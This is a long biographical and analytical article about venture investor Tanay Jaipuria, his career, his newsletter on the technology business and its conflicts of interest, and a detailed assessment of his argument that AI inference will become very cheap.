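# Tanay Jaipuria: career, newsletter and writing on the business of AI

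## Education, early jobs and the move into venture capital

Tanay Jaipuria is a partner at Wing Venture Capital, a firm in Palo Alto, California, that invests in young companies selling technology to businesses. He also writes *Tanay's Newsletter*, a free weekly publication about the technology business, which is probably where most people have come across his name. He reads company accounts closely and tries to work out who makes money from artificial intelligence and how. Reletter's June 2026 directory entry for the newsletter lists recent issues that break down the papers SpaceX and the robot maker Unitree filed before offering shares to the public.

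A venture capital firm raises a fund from large investors and uses it to buy stakes in young companies. Most of these companies will return little, and the firm hopes a few will grow enough to make up for the rest. A partner chooses investments and then advises the founders. Start-ups usually sell their shares in rounds. The first is the seed round, when the company may have little more than a team and an early product. The next is Series A, which normally comes once the product has some customers and the company needs money to grow. One investor "leads" each round, meaning it negotiates the terms and usually puts in the most money.

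One of Jaipuria's investments is Billables AI, which makes timekeeping software for lawyers. Billables AI (2024) announced a $3.9 million seed round led by Wing. Avenue Growth Partners later led a Series A of roughly $10.2 million, according to Trend Hunter's *AI Timekeeping Platforms*.

### Columbia, McKinsey and Harvard

The biography on the firm's website, Wing's *Tanay Jaipuria*, is the best source for his education and main jobs, though it has no dates in it. He took a bachelor's degree in computer science at Columbia University in New York, then worked as a consultant at McKinsey & Company, where his clients were in financial services, media and technology. (An older version of the biography, which survives as The Org's *Tanay Jaipuria*, has healthcare in place of media. That may be nothing more than a different choice of clients to mention.)

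After McKinsey, he went to Harvard Business School for an MBA and graduated as a Baker Scholar. The designation is the school's highest academic award, given to the top 5% of each graduating class. Ethier (2018), in *What It Means To Be A HBS Baker Scholar*, counted 47 Baker Scholars among that year's 915 graduates.

Laura Carpenter, one of the 2018 scholars, told Ethier how the school calculates the honour from course grades. Teachers grade each course on a curve, giving roughly the top 15 to 20% of students a 1, the bottom 10% a 3 and everyone else a 2. Each 3 cancels out a 1, and in 2018 the remaining 1s had to make up more than 69% of a student's grades. Someone with twenty courses, fifteen 1s and a single 3 would have qualified with 70%. Grades depend on class participation as well as exams, so the award goes to people who do well in nearly every subject and also argue well in class.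 Steve Murch, a Baker Scholar in 1991, wrote that it had made no difference to his income or reputation.

Investor directories and automated profiles list several shorter jobs that Wing leaves out. According to Draftboard's *Tanay Jaipuria*, he was a forward deployed engineer (one who gets the software working for a particular customer) at the data-analysis company Palantir, a software engineering intern at Google and at the games company Zynga, and a research assistant at Columbia Business School. Draftboard also lists an internship during his MBA on the investing team of Andreessen Horowitz, one of the best-known venture capital firms.

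me.sh's *Tanay Jaipuria* has much the same list, plus a summer at the bank Morgan Stanley and a fellowship at Rough Draft Ventures, which backs student founders. The two disagree about Palantir, which me.sh puts down as business development. Sites like these often copy from one another or from the same online CV, so their agreement on the rest counts for less than it might seem to. The Andreessen Horowitz internship would be the most interesting item if a better source turned up, since it would mean that he had tried venture investing years before Wing called him.

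### Product management at Meta

Jaipuria was a product manager at Meta. According to Wing, he led teams working on news feed ranking, which determines which posts each Facebook user sees and in what order. He also worked on Facebook's advertising products and later on tools that help Instagram creators earn a living from the platform.

Ranking and advertising are important to how Facebook makes money, because the feed holds people's attention and advertisers pay for it. This was useful training for Jaipuria, who went on to write about how technology companies make money.

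### How Wing hired him

Gaurav Garg, who announced the hire, co-founded Wing with Peter Wagner in 2013. He had previously started two network-equipment companies that went public, Redback Networks and Ruckus Wireless. He was also a partner at Sequoia Capital, a much larger venture firm, from 2001 to 2012, according to Wing's *Gaurav Garg*.

According to Garg in *Wing welcomes Tanay Jaipuria as partner*, Wing was thinking of incubating a company in early 2020. Incubating means helping to set up a business instead of waiting for founders to arrive with one, and the venture firm may also look for somebody to run it. Garg had done this at Sequoia, and Wing had helped incubate the software company Findem, where it has been lead investor from the start (Wing, 2026). Wing asked its contacts to suggest a possible founder for the new company, and several people independently named Jaipuria.

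That company did not succeed. Six months later, Wing was looking for another investing partner, and Jaipuria was one of the first people it called. They then talked for more than a year.

Garg gives some of the usual reasons for choosing Jaipuria, such as good judgement, curiosity and humility, and two more specific ones. Founders whom Jaipuria had helped, either with advice or as an angel investor (someone who puts their own money into very young companies), spoke well of him to Wing. He also already had a newsletter with readers. Happenstance's *Tanay Jaipuria*, an automated profile, puts his angel investments at more than 15. Garg confirms the angel investing but gives no number.

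### Working out the dates

Garg's post is also undated, but it was written after Facebook became Meta at the end of October 2021, because it calls Jaipuria's employer by the new name. *Who would take venture dollars from Facebook right now?* (Shen, 2021) described the company as "recently renamed" on 8 November. The call about the investing job came six months after early 2020, in the summer or early autumn of that year. The talks that followed lasted more than a year, so they ended in the second half of 2021 at the earliest.

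Zonebourse's *Tanay Jaipuria*, a French-language market-data profile, gives his start date at Wing as 01/04/2022, which is 1 April in French date order. This fits Garg's account well. The year looks safe and April is likely, but the exact day is less certain because databases often default to the first when only the month is known.

Sources disagree about how long Jaipuria worked at Meta before joining Wing. Garg credits him with four years in product there. YesPress' *Tanay Jaipuria*, a gushing web profile, gives him two, dating his MBA from 2018 to 2020 and his time at Meta from 2020 to 2022.

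The two accounts cannot both be right, even if Garg wrote his post after 2022. Jaipuria was already signing Wing's investment announcements by July 2023, and even if he had joined Wing that month, only about three years would have passed since 2020.

Counting back from April 2022 gives a better fit. Harvard Business School held its 2018 graduation in May, so a graduate who joined Meta that summer would have been there a little under four years by April 2022, which most people would round up to four. Since the MBA takes two years, he would have started it in 2016 and left McKinsey by then.

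| | YesPress | Dates that fit Garg |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | from 2014 | until about 2016 |
| Harvard MBA | 2018–2020 | about 2016–2018 |
| Meta | 2020–2022 | about 2018–2022 |
| Wing | from 2022 | from 2022, probably April |

Garg took part in hiring Jaipuria, and his firm had spent more than a year getting to know him. Garg might have rounded a number up, but it seems unlikely that he doubled it. YesPress also gets the newsletter's start date wrong. It says the newsletter began in 2022, along with the Wing job, but Garg was already writing about its readers when he announced the hire, and Reletter dates it to about 2019.

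Jaipuria's class year is unconfirmed. Ethier names only a few of the 47 Baker Scholars of 2018, and Jaipuria is not among those named. If he graduated in 2017, he would have had time for four years at Meta, with several months to spare. YesPress is the only source for his dates at Columbia, roughly 2010 to 2014.

### From web3 to AI

When Wing hired Jaipuria, Garg announced three areas in which Jaipuria would invest. One was "verticalized" SaaS (software as a service), which is subscription software that runs on the seller's servers and serves a single industry, such as dentistry or construction. Another was product-led growth, where an application spreads because people try it and bring in their colleagues, with salespeople playing a smaller part. The last was infrastructure and tools for web3, enthusiasts' name for internet services built on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies.

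The list changes gradually in later biographies. The Org's version has SaaS applications, marketplaces where businesses trade with each other, and web3. Zonebourse's lists data products first, followed by SaaS applications and web3 tools. Wing's current biography drops web3 and lists AI-powered applications, and data and AI infrastructure, meaning the systems that other companies use to store data and to build and run AI. The rest of it matches Zonebourse's almost word for word, so somebody at Wing seems to have rewritten only the line on his investments.

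None of these biographies explains the change. Much of the venture industry made the same change after cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022 and ChatGPT appeared that November, so it is weak evidence of personal foresight.

His investments help to date the shift. In July 2023, Wing led the seed round of Outverse, which makes software for running online communities of a product's users, according to Tech.eu's *UK-based Outverse raises 6 million to bring AI-powered tools* (2023). Jaipuria and DeWitt gave Wing's reasons in *Stepping into the Outverse*, and those reasons belong to the older list. They argued that the best product-led companies also build a community that improves the product, recommends it and answers other users' questions, and that companies were trying to do this on Slack and Discord, chat services not designed for the purpose. They presented AI as a feature that makes answers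 easier to find.

By October 2024, Wing was backing a company whose product was itself AI. Billables AI records what lawyers do across the programs they use, then writes up the billable entry and assigns it to the right client and case. The company's seed round announcement quotes Jaipuria as the Wing partner, and he also wrote Wing's post on the deal, *Partnering with Billables to automate operations for professional services*. He recalled in the post that, while looking into the company, Wing found that timesheets were among the tasks lawyers and similar professionals disliked most.

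Kay.ai, a similar company, followed in March 2025. An insurance broker forwards an email or uploads a PDF, and the software extracts the details, enters them on several insurers' websites and returns quotes. Kay.ai (2025), in *Kay.ai Raises $3M to Eliminate Data Entry Work in Insurance Operations*, named Wing as lead investor and quoted Jaipuria, who said he was drawn by the shortage of insurance workers, software that works with brokers' existing systems, and founders who combined machine-learning experience with attention to usability. By the company's own account in the press release, early customers saved two hours per application at a quarter of the cost.

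Older automation tools tend to break when a website changes slightly, but Kay.ai says its software adapts. The company is targeting the roughly $300 billion it estimates businesses spend on outsourcing this kind of office work. Wing's *Partnering with Kay AI to automate insurance operations* (2025) classes the deal under "agentic workforce", a term for AI systems that carry out routine office tasks from start to finish. Billables AI also fits this description.

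Wing's page on Jaipuria names two current companies, Outverse and Notch, and lists the others only as "Private". Two AI start-ups are called Notch. One sells to insurers, and SiliconANGLE (2026) did not include Wing among the investors in that company's Series A. The other makes advertisements with AI and is the likelier match. Its co-founder, Vinay Jain, titled his launch post *When Madmen meets AI*, and NFX's investor directory, *Your Intro Paths to Tanay Jaipuria*, lists a company called MadMen AI among Jaipuria's investments. StartupIntros' *Seed funding round for MadMen AI raising $5M in February 2023* names Wing as joint leader of the round but does not mention Jaipuria.

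MadMen AI may have changed its name to Notch, but no announcement confirms that or Jaipuria's part in the 2023 round. If it did, and if the deal was his, he backed an AI company five months before Outverse and began turning towards AI within a year of joining Wing.

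## The newsletter: origins, format and readers

Jaipuria was publishing essays online before he had a newsletter or a job in venture capital. In *Self-driving cars and the trolley problem*, an essay about artificial intelligence from his time at McKinsey, he asked what a driverless car should do when every available move kills somebody. He first posted it on Medium, and the Daily Dot, an online news outlet, reposted it. He begins with Google's recent announcement that its cars had driven a million miles, which dates the essay to about mid-2015.

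In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Jaipuria quotes a survey in which 68.2% of professional philosophers would divert it. He points out that most people who would divert the tram would refuse to push a man off a bridge to stop it, although either act kills one person to save five. He adds that counting lives ignores who the people are, and that a self-driving car that considered this would need Google or Apple to put a value on each life. He leaves the matter open and ends by asking whether a car should favour the person who bought it.

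The philosophy is a bit loose. He quotes Kant's rule about acting only on principles that could become universal laws, but explains it as the rule against using people merely as means, which is a separate formulation. Still, his approach resembles that of his later writing, where he also takes a piece of news, borrows a framework and applies it to cases.

The author's note under the essay describes him as being at McKinsey, and previously at Palantir, Google, Zynga and Columbia. Authors usually supply these notes themselves, so this is better evidence for the short early jobs than the automated profiles.

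### When it began

In June 2026, Reletter listed the newsletter as founded seven years earlier. Directories round such figures, so it could have started anytime from the second half of 2018 to the end of 2019. If the most likely dates for his career are right, Jaipuria was then in his first or second year at Meta.

The newsletter was therefore two or three years old when Jaipuria joined Wing. It was probably too new to have led to the introduction in early 2020, which Garg attributes to personal recommendations. It would have been more useful during the long talks that followed, because Wing could read his opinions on technology companies as he published them. Garg mentions the newsletter when he praises Jaipuria for forming his own views.

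### Format and frequency

Jaipuria publishes on Substack, a service that emails a writer's work to subscribers and keeps an archive on the web. Substack lets writers charge for some or all of their issues, but Reletter lists only free ones for him. In each of the five most recent issues in Reletter's June 2026 entry, he opens by introducing himself as a partner at Wing, calling the publication "a weekly newsletter about the business of the technology industry", inviting people to subscribe and greeting them with "Hi friends".

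Reletter counts 179 issues over seven years, or close to one every two weeks, so "weekly" overstates how often the newsletter has appeared across its whole run. The count may be too low, since a directory can miss older issues.

He may also have written less often in the early years. In spring 2026 he published roughly weekly. The issues on Unitree and SpaceX came out eight days apart, and the three before them appeared within the previous month or so. He then sent nothing for two weeks.

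### Readers

The firmest subscriber figures are in Jaipuria's sign-up lines. In an autumn 2024 issue, he invited people to join "9,000+ subscribers". The same invitation gives the number as 10,000+ in *Five lessons in building robust AI agents from coding agents*, an essay of his on the website of the firm Wing.

The higher figures come from weaker sources. Happenstance listed "over 11,000" in May 2026, and a YesPress profile from the same year listed more than 12,000.

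| Date | Subscribers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 9,000+ | An issue of the newsletter |
| Undated, probably later | 10,000+ | Sign-up line in *Five lessons* |
| May 2026 | over 11,000 | Happenstance |
| 2026 | 12,000+ | YesPress |

These numbers are consistent with slow, steady growth of about a third in under two years. YesPress also claims that the newsletter passed 12,000 subscribers in 2024, which is hard to believe. The newsletter would have had to gain about 3,000 in the last weeks of that year, and Jaipuria would have been understating his readership when he advertised 10,000.

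YesPress reports that he has more than 72,000 followers on X, about six for every newsletter subscriber, on an account he opened in 2008. Happenstance lists 73,100 "connections" without explaining their source, and his X followers may well account for most of them. A follower is usually a weaker sign of interest than a subscriber, because following somebody on X takes one click and the site may seldom show their posts.

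A subscriber count is only the number of addresses on a mailing list. Some belong to people who stopped opening the emails years ago. Other people read issues on the web or get them from a colleague without subscribing. Writers can also see an open rate, which Substack measures by placing a tiny image in each email and recording when it loads. The open rate is unreliable because some email programs load images automatically and others block them.

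Public reactions are also a poor guide to readership, because most people who read a newsletter by email never leave one. The five issues from spring 2026 drew between 18 and 29 reactions each, an average of about 22, or roughly one for every 500 of the 12,000 subscribers.

### What he writes about

Reletter's five issues give a fair idea of the newsletter's range. The earliest, *To Train or Not to Train*, is about whether companies should train their own AI models. The next two covered AI's unpopularity with the public and lessons from listed technology companies' quarterly results. The last two were the breakdowns of the Unitree and SpaceX filings. Only two of the five titles mention AI or model training, so the newsletter was still not purely about AI in 2026.

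His subjects in 2024 were closer to the work Wing had hired him for. YesPress mentions a breakdown of ServiceTitan's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. ServiceTitan makes software for running plumbing, heating and similar businesses, an example of the single-industry software that Garg had named as one of Jaipuria's areas. YesPress also mentions Reddit's plans to license its users' posts as data, the economics of AI web browsers and, outside business, recommendations of Studio Ghibli films.

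One of his essays exists in two versions, which may show that he is adding AI to his older material. *Everything from Tanay Jaipuria*, eChai Ventures' reading list for founders, recommends the newsletter version, which is about why start-ups succeed at one moment and fail at another. According to eChai, he explains how cheaper GPS made Uber possible and how a rule on banking data did the same for Plaid, which connects apps to people's bank accounts.

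The version on Wing's site, *Startups and timing*, uses different cases. Jaipuria pairs failures of the dot-com boom with later successes. One pair is Webvan, a grocery service that went bankrupt in 2001, and Instacart. He suggests checking whether the technology is ready, whether customers' habits have changed and whether the price makes sense before starting a company. Webvan's customers could order from a desktop computer, but without smartphones the company had no good way to direct the people who collected and delivered the groceries.

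He ends with AI, which he treats as both a new enabling technology and a cheaper alternative to human labour. He argues that some ideas that failed before may now work, and gives the legal-services start-up Atrium as a possible example. He values Instacart as a listed company, so this version must date from after its share offering in September 2023. eChai's summary doesn't mention AI, which would fit an older essay that gained a section on AI when Wing took it over, but the summary is only a few lines long, so this is weak evidence.

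By autumn 2024, Jaipuria was writing whole essays about AI. One that autumn covered the falling price of AI models, and later ones covered AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. His writing therefore turned to AI at about the same time as his investments did. Wing has changed how it describes his investments, but not how it describes his writing. The older biography at The Org and Wing's current one both describe him as sharing thoughts on "startups, technology, and business".

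### How the newsletter helps his job

A venture investor needs to hear about good companies early, preferably before other firms do. NFX lists Jaipuria's usual investment as $1.5 million, within a range of $100,000 to $5 million, and Wing's current fund as $600 million. Investors like him back only a few companies a year, so one promising founder among his readers can help him more than another thousand subscribers.

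Several of his essays address founders directly. *Five lessons* is advice for people building AI agents, based on AI's success at writing code. Code has strict rules, many documented examples, and tests that show within seconds whether something works. Jaipuria suggests ways to reproduce these conditions in other fields. A legal start-up could collect contracts in which lawyers have explained why they added or removed each clause. A company that sends sales emails could try them on simulated customers first, then have a second AI check the personal details.

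He also recommends splitting a job among specialised agents. To vet a new business customer, a financial company might have one agent read the incorporation papers, a second check sanctions lists, a third look for suspicious transactions and a fourth make the decision. He ends by asking readers to send their own lessons to his Wing email address.

He goes further in Wing's *The rise of the agentic workforce*, where he maps start-ups that sell AI "colleagues" for jobs such as sales, customer support and software testing. He asks readers to email him about any company he has missed, which can improve the map and also bring him, as an investor, the names of start-ups he has not heard of. He points out jobs that no AI colleague yet covers, including design and product management, which a founder could easily read as openings. He ends by saying that Wing is "very excited" about the field and asking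 anyone building such a product to get in touch.

Jaipuria ends *The plummeting cost of intelligence* with a similar invitation to founders who are making AI cheaper to run or building products that depend on cheap AI. *Startups and timing* has no such invitation.

Republication gives Wing articles for its site from a writer with an established readership. It also brings Jaipuria more subscribers, since the firm left the newsletter's sign-up line in the middle of *Five lessons*.

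### The conflict of interest

The newsletter is free, and Jaipuria earns his living by investing in some of the markets he writes about. If his readers come to believe that AI agents will take over a large share of office work, Wing's portfolio companies may find it easier to win customers and raise their next round. He also has a reason to be kind to founders, since he may want to invest in their companies later.

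In the clearest example, his essay on the agentic workforce, Jaipuria argues that AI colleagues compete for the money companies spend on wages, which in almost every field is at least ten times what they spend on software. An investor in such companies has an interest in others accepting this argument. The essay probably dates from early 2025, because he refers to DeepSeek's R1, a cheap Chinese model released that January, as a recent development. Wing had led the seed round of Billables AI a few months before, and it announced its investment in Kay.ai in March 2025 under the same "agentic workforce" label.

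Neither company belonged on the map, because he limited it to jobs found in most businesses and left industries such as law and insurance for later. The argument about wages would still help both companies.

In his defense, Jaipuria names his employer at the top of each of the five issues that Reletter lists, before giving any opinion, and the phrase "we at Wing" makes clear that the enthusiasm is Wing's. He also includes facts that don't suit an investor. In the same essay, he writes that most AI colleagues are still "far off from the performance of humans" in the jobs they are named after and can handle only a few of the tasks involved.

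Jaipuria credits his sources carefully. In *The plummeting cost of intelligence*, he attributes a chart showing a 240-fold fall in the price of AI to Elad Gil, another investor, so readers can trace the figure. They can also check the numbers in his articles on share offerings against the companies' filings. YesPress mistakenly praises Jaipuria for measuring the fall in price himself, and it dates the essay to 2023, although the essay discusses OpenAI's o1 model, which came out in September 2024.

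Naming an employer still discloses much less than naming investments. Wing's page on Jaipuria has ten entries under his current companies, but eight read only "Private". Some of those companies may not have launched yet. That can't explain all the gaps, since Wing publicly announced Billables AI and Kay.ai and the page names neither, so "Private" may mean only that a company's shares don't trade on a stock exchange. Readers can't use the page to check whether an essay about a type of start-up covers one that Wing partly owns.

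Jaipuria's conflict of interest as an investor is a bigger problem in some issues of the newsletter than in others. A seed investor has little obvious stake in what people think of SpaceX's accounts, and readers can check what he writes about them against the public filing. He has more to gain if readers believe his predictions of how much companies will spend on the kind of AI product Wing invests in, and they have no filing to check those against.

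## His argument that AI will become very cheap to use

In autumn 2024, Jaipuria argued in *The plummeting cost of intelligence* that AI was getting cheaper so fast that founders should design products for far lower AI prices. He was right that any given level of ability gets cheaper quickly. Many companies' AI bills have grown anyway, because they keep moving to better models and giving them longer tasks.

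AI companies charge for their language models by the token, a short piece of text. An average word is one or two tokens, according to *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Companies usually list one price per million tokens of input, the text a customer sends, and a higher price for output, the text the model writes. Most training happens before a model goes on sale, but somebody has to pay for inference, the computing that produces the output, every time a customer uses the model.

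OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens when it came out in March 2023. A question of 1,500 tokens with an answer of 500 therefore cost 7.5 cents. With GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024 at $0.15 and $0.60, the same question and answer cost about a twentieth of a cent. For a company with a million such questions a month, the monthly bill would have fallen from $75,000 to $525.

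### The five causes

Jaipuria admits that inference bills were rising, then gives five reasons to expect the cost of using AI to approach zero for most purposes.

He begins with competition. Meta and others had matched GPT-4 with open models, which anyone can download and run. Several hosting companies rent out the same open model, so they compete largely on price and speed. Jaipuria thought OpenAI's o1, which does more computing before it answers, might raise costs for a while, but he expected rivals to catch up and prices to start falling again.

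Competition can't hold prices below cost for long, but the other four causes lower the cost itself. One is better chips and software. Jaipuria cites Amazon's claim that servers with its Inferentia chips cut the cost of inference by up to 70% compared with similar Amazon servers, though this is a best-case figure from the seller. He adds that engineers were learning to get more work out of each chip.

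Smaller models are the best-supported cause he gives for falling costs. Meta's Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released a year earlier. The newer model has 8 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training, while the older one has 70 billion. Models of this kind use all their parameters for every token, so the newer one needs roughly a ninth of the computing. Prices collected by the research group Epoch AI fit this fairly well. The 70B model cost $0.76 per million tokens in December 2023, and the 8B model cost $0.15 the following April, about a fifth as much.

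Jaipuria names two ways to make small models better value. In distillation, developers train a small model on a larger one's answers. In quantization, they store each parameter with fewer digits, which saves memory and computation.

The fourth cause he gives is new model designs. Almost all language models are transformers, which compare each token with the ones before it, so the computation grows quickly as texts get longer. State space models keep a compressed running record instead. Jaipuria mentions small models from the Mamba family that beat transformers of the same size. Transformers still dominated the market, so the new designs were a reason to expect future savings but can't explain much of the fall that had already happened.

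The last is running models on the user's own phone or laptop, as Apple was about to do with two small models. Jaipuria writes that this takes the cost "effectively" to zero, which is true for the software company, though the user pays for the device and the electricity.

Appenzeller, who published a similar list that November, was more cautious and expected prices to keep falling but thought the rate might slow. Quantization had gone from 16 bits per parameter towards 4, and it is unclear how much further it can go.

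Jaipuria advises founders not to worry much about inference costs or try to reduce them too early, as long as they aren't burning a lot of cash on inference. He also advises them to think about products that would make sense at a tenth or a hundredth of the current price.

### Where the 240-fold figure comes from

The essay is best known for a figure from Elad Gil's chart, which shows that GPT-4-level intelligence became 240 times cheaper in 18 months. YesPress calls that figure one of the most cited in AI economics.

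The chart shows the price falling from $180 per million tokens to less than $1. A 240-fold drop from $180 gives $0.75, and over 18 months it equals a drop of about 39-fold per year (240^(2/3)).

Both prices appear to be input and output prices added together. GPT-4o mini's two prices, which Dataku (2026) also lists, add up to $0.75. The standard GPT-4's add up to only $90, but OpenAI charged twice as much for a version that accepted longer texts, so Gil probably started from that version's total of $180.

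That choice is defensible because GPT-4o mini also accepts long texts. But most customers used the standard GPT-4, and starting from its price halves the result. Adding the input and output prices together is also unusual. Epoch AI's figures match a mix of three input tokens to one output token, which is closer to how people use the models.

The choice of cheaper model has an even larger effect. *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies* compares GPT-4 with the full-sized GPT-4o and finds that the price fell from $36 to $4 in 17 months.

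| Comparison | Price per million tokens | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Long-text GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini, input plus output | $180 to $0.75 | 240-fold |
| Standard GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini, input plus output | $90 to $0.75 | 120-fold |
| Standard GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini, Epoch AI's prices | $37.50 to $0.26 | about 144-fold |
| Standard GPT-4 to the cheapest model with its MMLU score, Epoch AI's prices | $37.50 to $2.19 | about 17-fold |
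| Standard GPT-4 to GPT-4o, 80% input | $36 to $4 | 9-fold |

Whether GPT-4o mini equals GPT-4 depends on the test. Epoch AI doesn't list it among the models that reached GPT-4's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The cheapest model to reach that score by autumn 2024 was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, at $0.13, had already outscored GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, which makes the fall in price almost 290-fold. But GPT-4 was easy to beat on these questions, because it got only 33% right and guessing would have got about 25%. So 240-fold is a possible estimate, but towards the high end.

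In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the price fell about 150-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. That is far too high for GPT-4o but close to the figure for GPT-4o mini, so he seems to have mixed up the two newer models.

### How fast prices fall

Altman's general rule was that a given level of AI gets ten times cheaper every year. Appenzeller found the same rate by tracking the cheapest model above a fixed MMLU score. The cheapest model that matched GPT-3's score cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $0.06 three years later. For a score near GPT-4's, the price fell 62-fold in the 20 months after March 2023. A tenfold yearly fall would be about a 32-fold fall over 18 months, far less than Gil's 240-fold figure.

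Epoch AI looked at six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on the science questions fell 40-fold a year, almost the same rate as Gil's. The fastest falls were all recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

Stanford's AI Index gives a different figure that is easy to confuse with Gil's. It found that the price of using AI at the level of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Silicon Canals describes this period as about 18 months, although the dates are 23 months apart.

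*Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), a later, unsigned article from Jaipuria's firm, Wing VC, puts the fall in the price of GPT-4-level performance at about 300-fold between March 2023 and 2026. The article repeats the tenfold rule, but 300-fold over roughly 41 months is only a little more than fivefold a year. If Gil's 240-fold figure were measured in the same way, nearly all of the 300-fold fall would have happened by autumn 2024.

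### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

These estimates all hold ability constant, but many customers want the best model available. The launch price of OpenAI's main models fell from $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 to $10, then $5, then $1.25 for GPT-5, according to Wing VC. It rose back to about $5 with GPT-5.5. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to eChai Ventures' *How much does it cost to run AI features* (2026).

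With three input tokens for each output token, that comes to $20 per million tokens, compared with $37.50 for GPT-4 three and a half years earlier. The leading model's price had fallen by less than half. AI companies now sell several sizes of model at once, so it isn't obvious which one to compare with GPT-4, but no reasonable choice among the top models gives a fall close to 240-fold.

The cheaper models fit Jaipuria's argument much better. OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.10 and $0.50, slightly less than GPT-4o mini did in 2024, and are far more capable. Customers who are content with models as capable as last year's do get the savings he predicted.

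Most companies don't seem content with older, cheaper models. Wing VC cites a Menlo Ventures survey in which 66% of companies' AI workloads moved to the newest model within months, while only 11% changed supplier to save money. Holmes reported in *Why Replit is Betting AI Prices Will Never Come Down* that the price of the best models had hardly moved in a year, while coding products such as Replit and Cursor needed more computing to get better results.

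The number of tokens per task has also grown. Reasoning models like o1 write out long workings before they answer, and customers pay for these as output. Agents go through many steps and often reread much of the same material at each one. Wing VC cites a Stanford lab's finding that a coding agent uses roughly 1,000 times as many tokens on a task as a chatbot does on a question about code. If tokens became ten times cheaper, a switch from chatbot to agent would still multiply the cost by 100, though this may well be worth it because the agent does much more work.

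Jaipuria treated o1 as a temporary exception. Rivals caught up with it, as he expected, but reasoning models like it also became common. Wing VC cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in which reasoning models' share of all tokens rose from almost nothing in late 2023 to more than half two years later.

Company spending on AI has risen along with usage, according to the expense-tracking firm Ramp, cited in Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026). May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, told Axios that model developers would have to raise prices when they went public.

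### Gross margins

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering a product. If a customer pays $100 a month and the company spends $40 on inference and $10 on hosting and support, the gross margin is 50%. The remaining $50 has to cover salaries, marketing and research. Wing VC's *Software ate the world, now hardware is eating software* estimates that traditional SaaS companies have gross margins of 75 to 90%. Their margins are high because an extra user costs them almost nothing, whereas an AI company pays for inference on every request a user makes.

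Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* reports that the investment firm ICONIQ polled about 300 executives and found that average margins on AI products rose from 41% in 2024 to 45% in 2025. ICONIQ's July 2026 report projects 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027, according to CloudZero. The trend supports Jaipuria's argument, though the last two figures are forecasts.

Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before, as Muppidi showed in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*. OpenAI expected a gross margin of 46% for 2025 but got 33%, lower than the year before. Anthropic's margin improved greatly from a year in which it spent $1.94 to deliver each dollar of sales, but the company still expected to miss its goal by 10 percentage points.

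| Gross margin | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI products in ICONIQ's survey | 41% | 45% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 33% |
| Anthropic | −94% | about 40%, as expected that December |

OpenAI blamed its fall largely on having to buy expensive computing at the last minute when demand exceeded its plans, according to a report quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers*. Jaipuria's five causes don't include this kind of shortage, which can raise the cost of inference even as chips and models improve.

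Some reported margins are much higher. OpenAI's "compute margin" reached 70% in October 2025, according to SaaStr's *Have AI gross margins really turned the corner*, and Wing VC cites an estimate of about 70% for Anthropic's inference margin in mid-2026. These measures are narrower, and Anthropic's, for instance, leaves out the cost of free users. Even healthy gross margins may not make a developer profitable. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* finds that OpenAI probably didn't earn back GPT-5's development costs in the four months before a newer model replaced it.

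When a developer such as OpenAI cuts its costs, the start-ups that buy its AI benefit only if it also cuts its prices. Competition is supposed to push prices down, but it works less well when customers insist on the newest model.

The companies that depend most on the best models have struggled most with their margins. Ten of the fastest-growing AI start-ups averaged gross margins of only 25%, nextbigteng reported in *The State of AI 2025*. Replit's gross margin ranged from −14% to 36% during 2025 as its coding agent ran up model costs, according to Muppidi in *Replit's Margins Illustrate the High Costs of Coding Agents*. Real margins may be lower at some companies. The Information found that some start-ups, including Cursor, book part of their inference costs as marketing, which raises their gross margin without changing their total loss.

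Companies that add a little AI to an existing product have had less trouble. According to CloudZero, the website builder Wix told investors that its AI costs "remained minimal", and Doximity, a network for doctors, told the US securities regulator that its own were not material. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, is in between. Model costs reduced its margin by 10 points in two years, but it was still 80%, according to TBPN Digest's *AI token costs are rising, not falling* (2025).

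Jaipuria's advice was therefore sound for a company like Wix and risky for one like Replit. He made an exception for costs that burn a lot of cash, which would cover a founder with a negative gross margin. But the essay gives founders little help in telling whether they are more like Wix or Replit, and the remedies that have worked are the kind of optimization he told them to put off. Cursor reportedly reached a small gross profit in April 2026 by moving about 80% of requests to its own model, according to Wing VC. eChai Ventures recommends tracking the cost of each feature per user from the first day, and estimates that sending easy requests to cheap models, reusing stored input and running non-urgent work in batches can often cut bills by more than half.

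The other half of his advice, to plan for products that need huge quantities of cheap tokens, has held up better, because the products it described in 2024 resemble today's agents.

### His later essay on margins

Jaipuria returned to the subject in his 2025 essay *The State of AI Gross Margins in 2025*. eChai Ventures recommends it to founders for its "grounded numbers" on what real start-ups spend to deliver AI products. That description doesn't include his conclusions, so it is unclear from this whether he changed his mind about how much founders should worry. His choice of subject suggests that, within about a year, he thought inference costs deserved a closer look.

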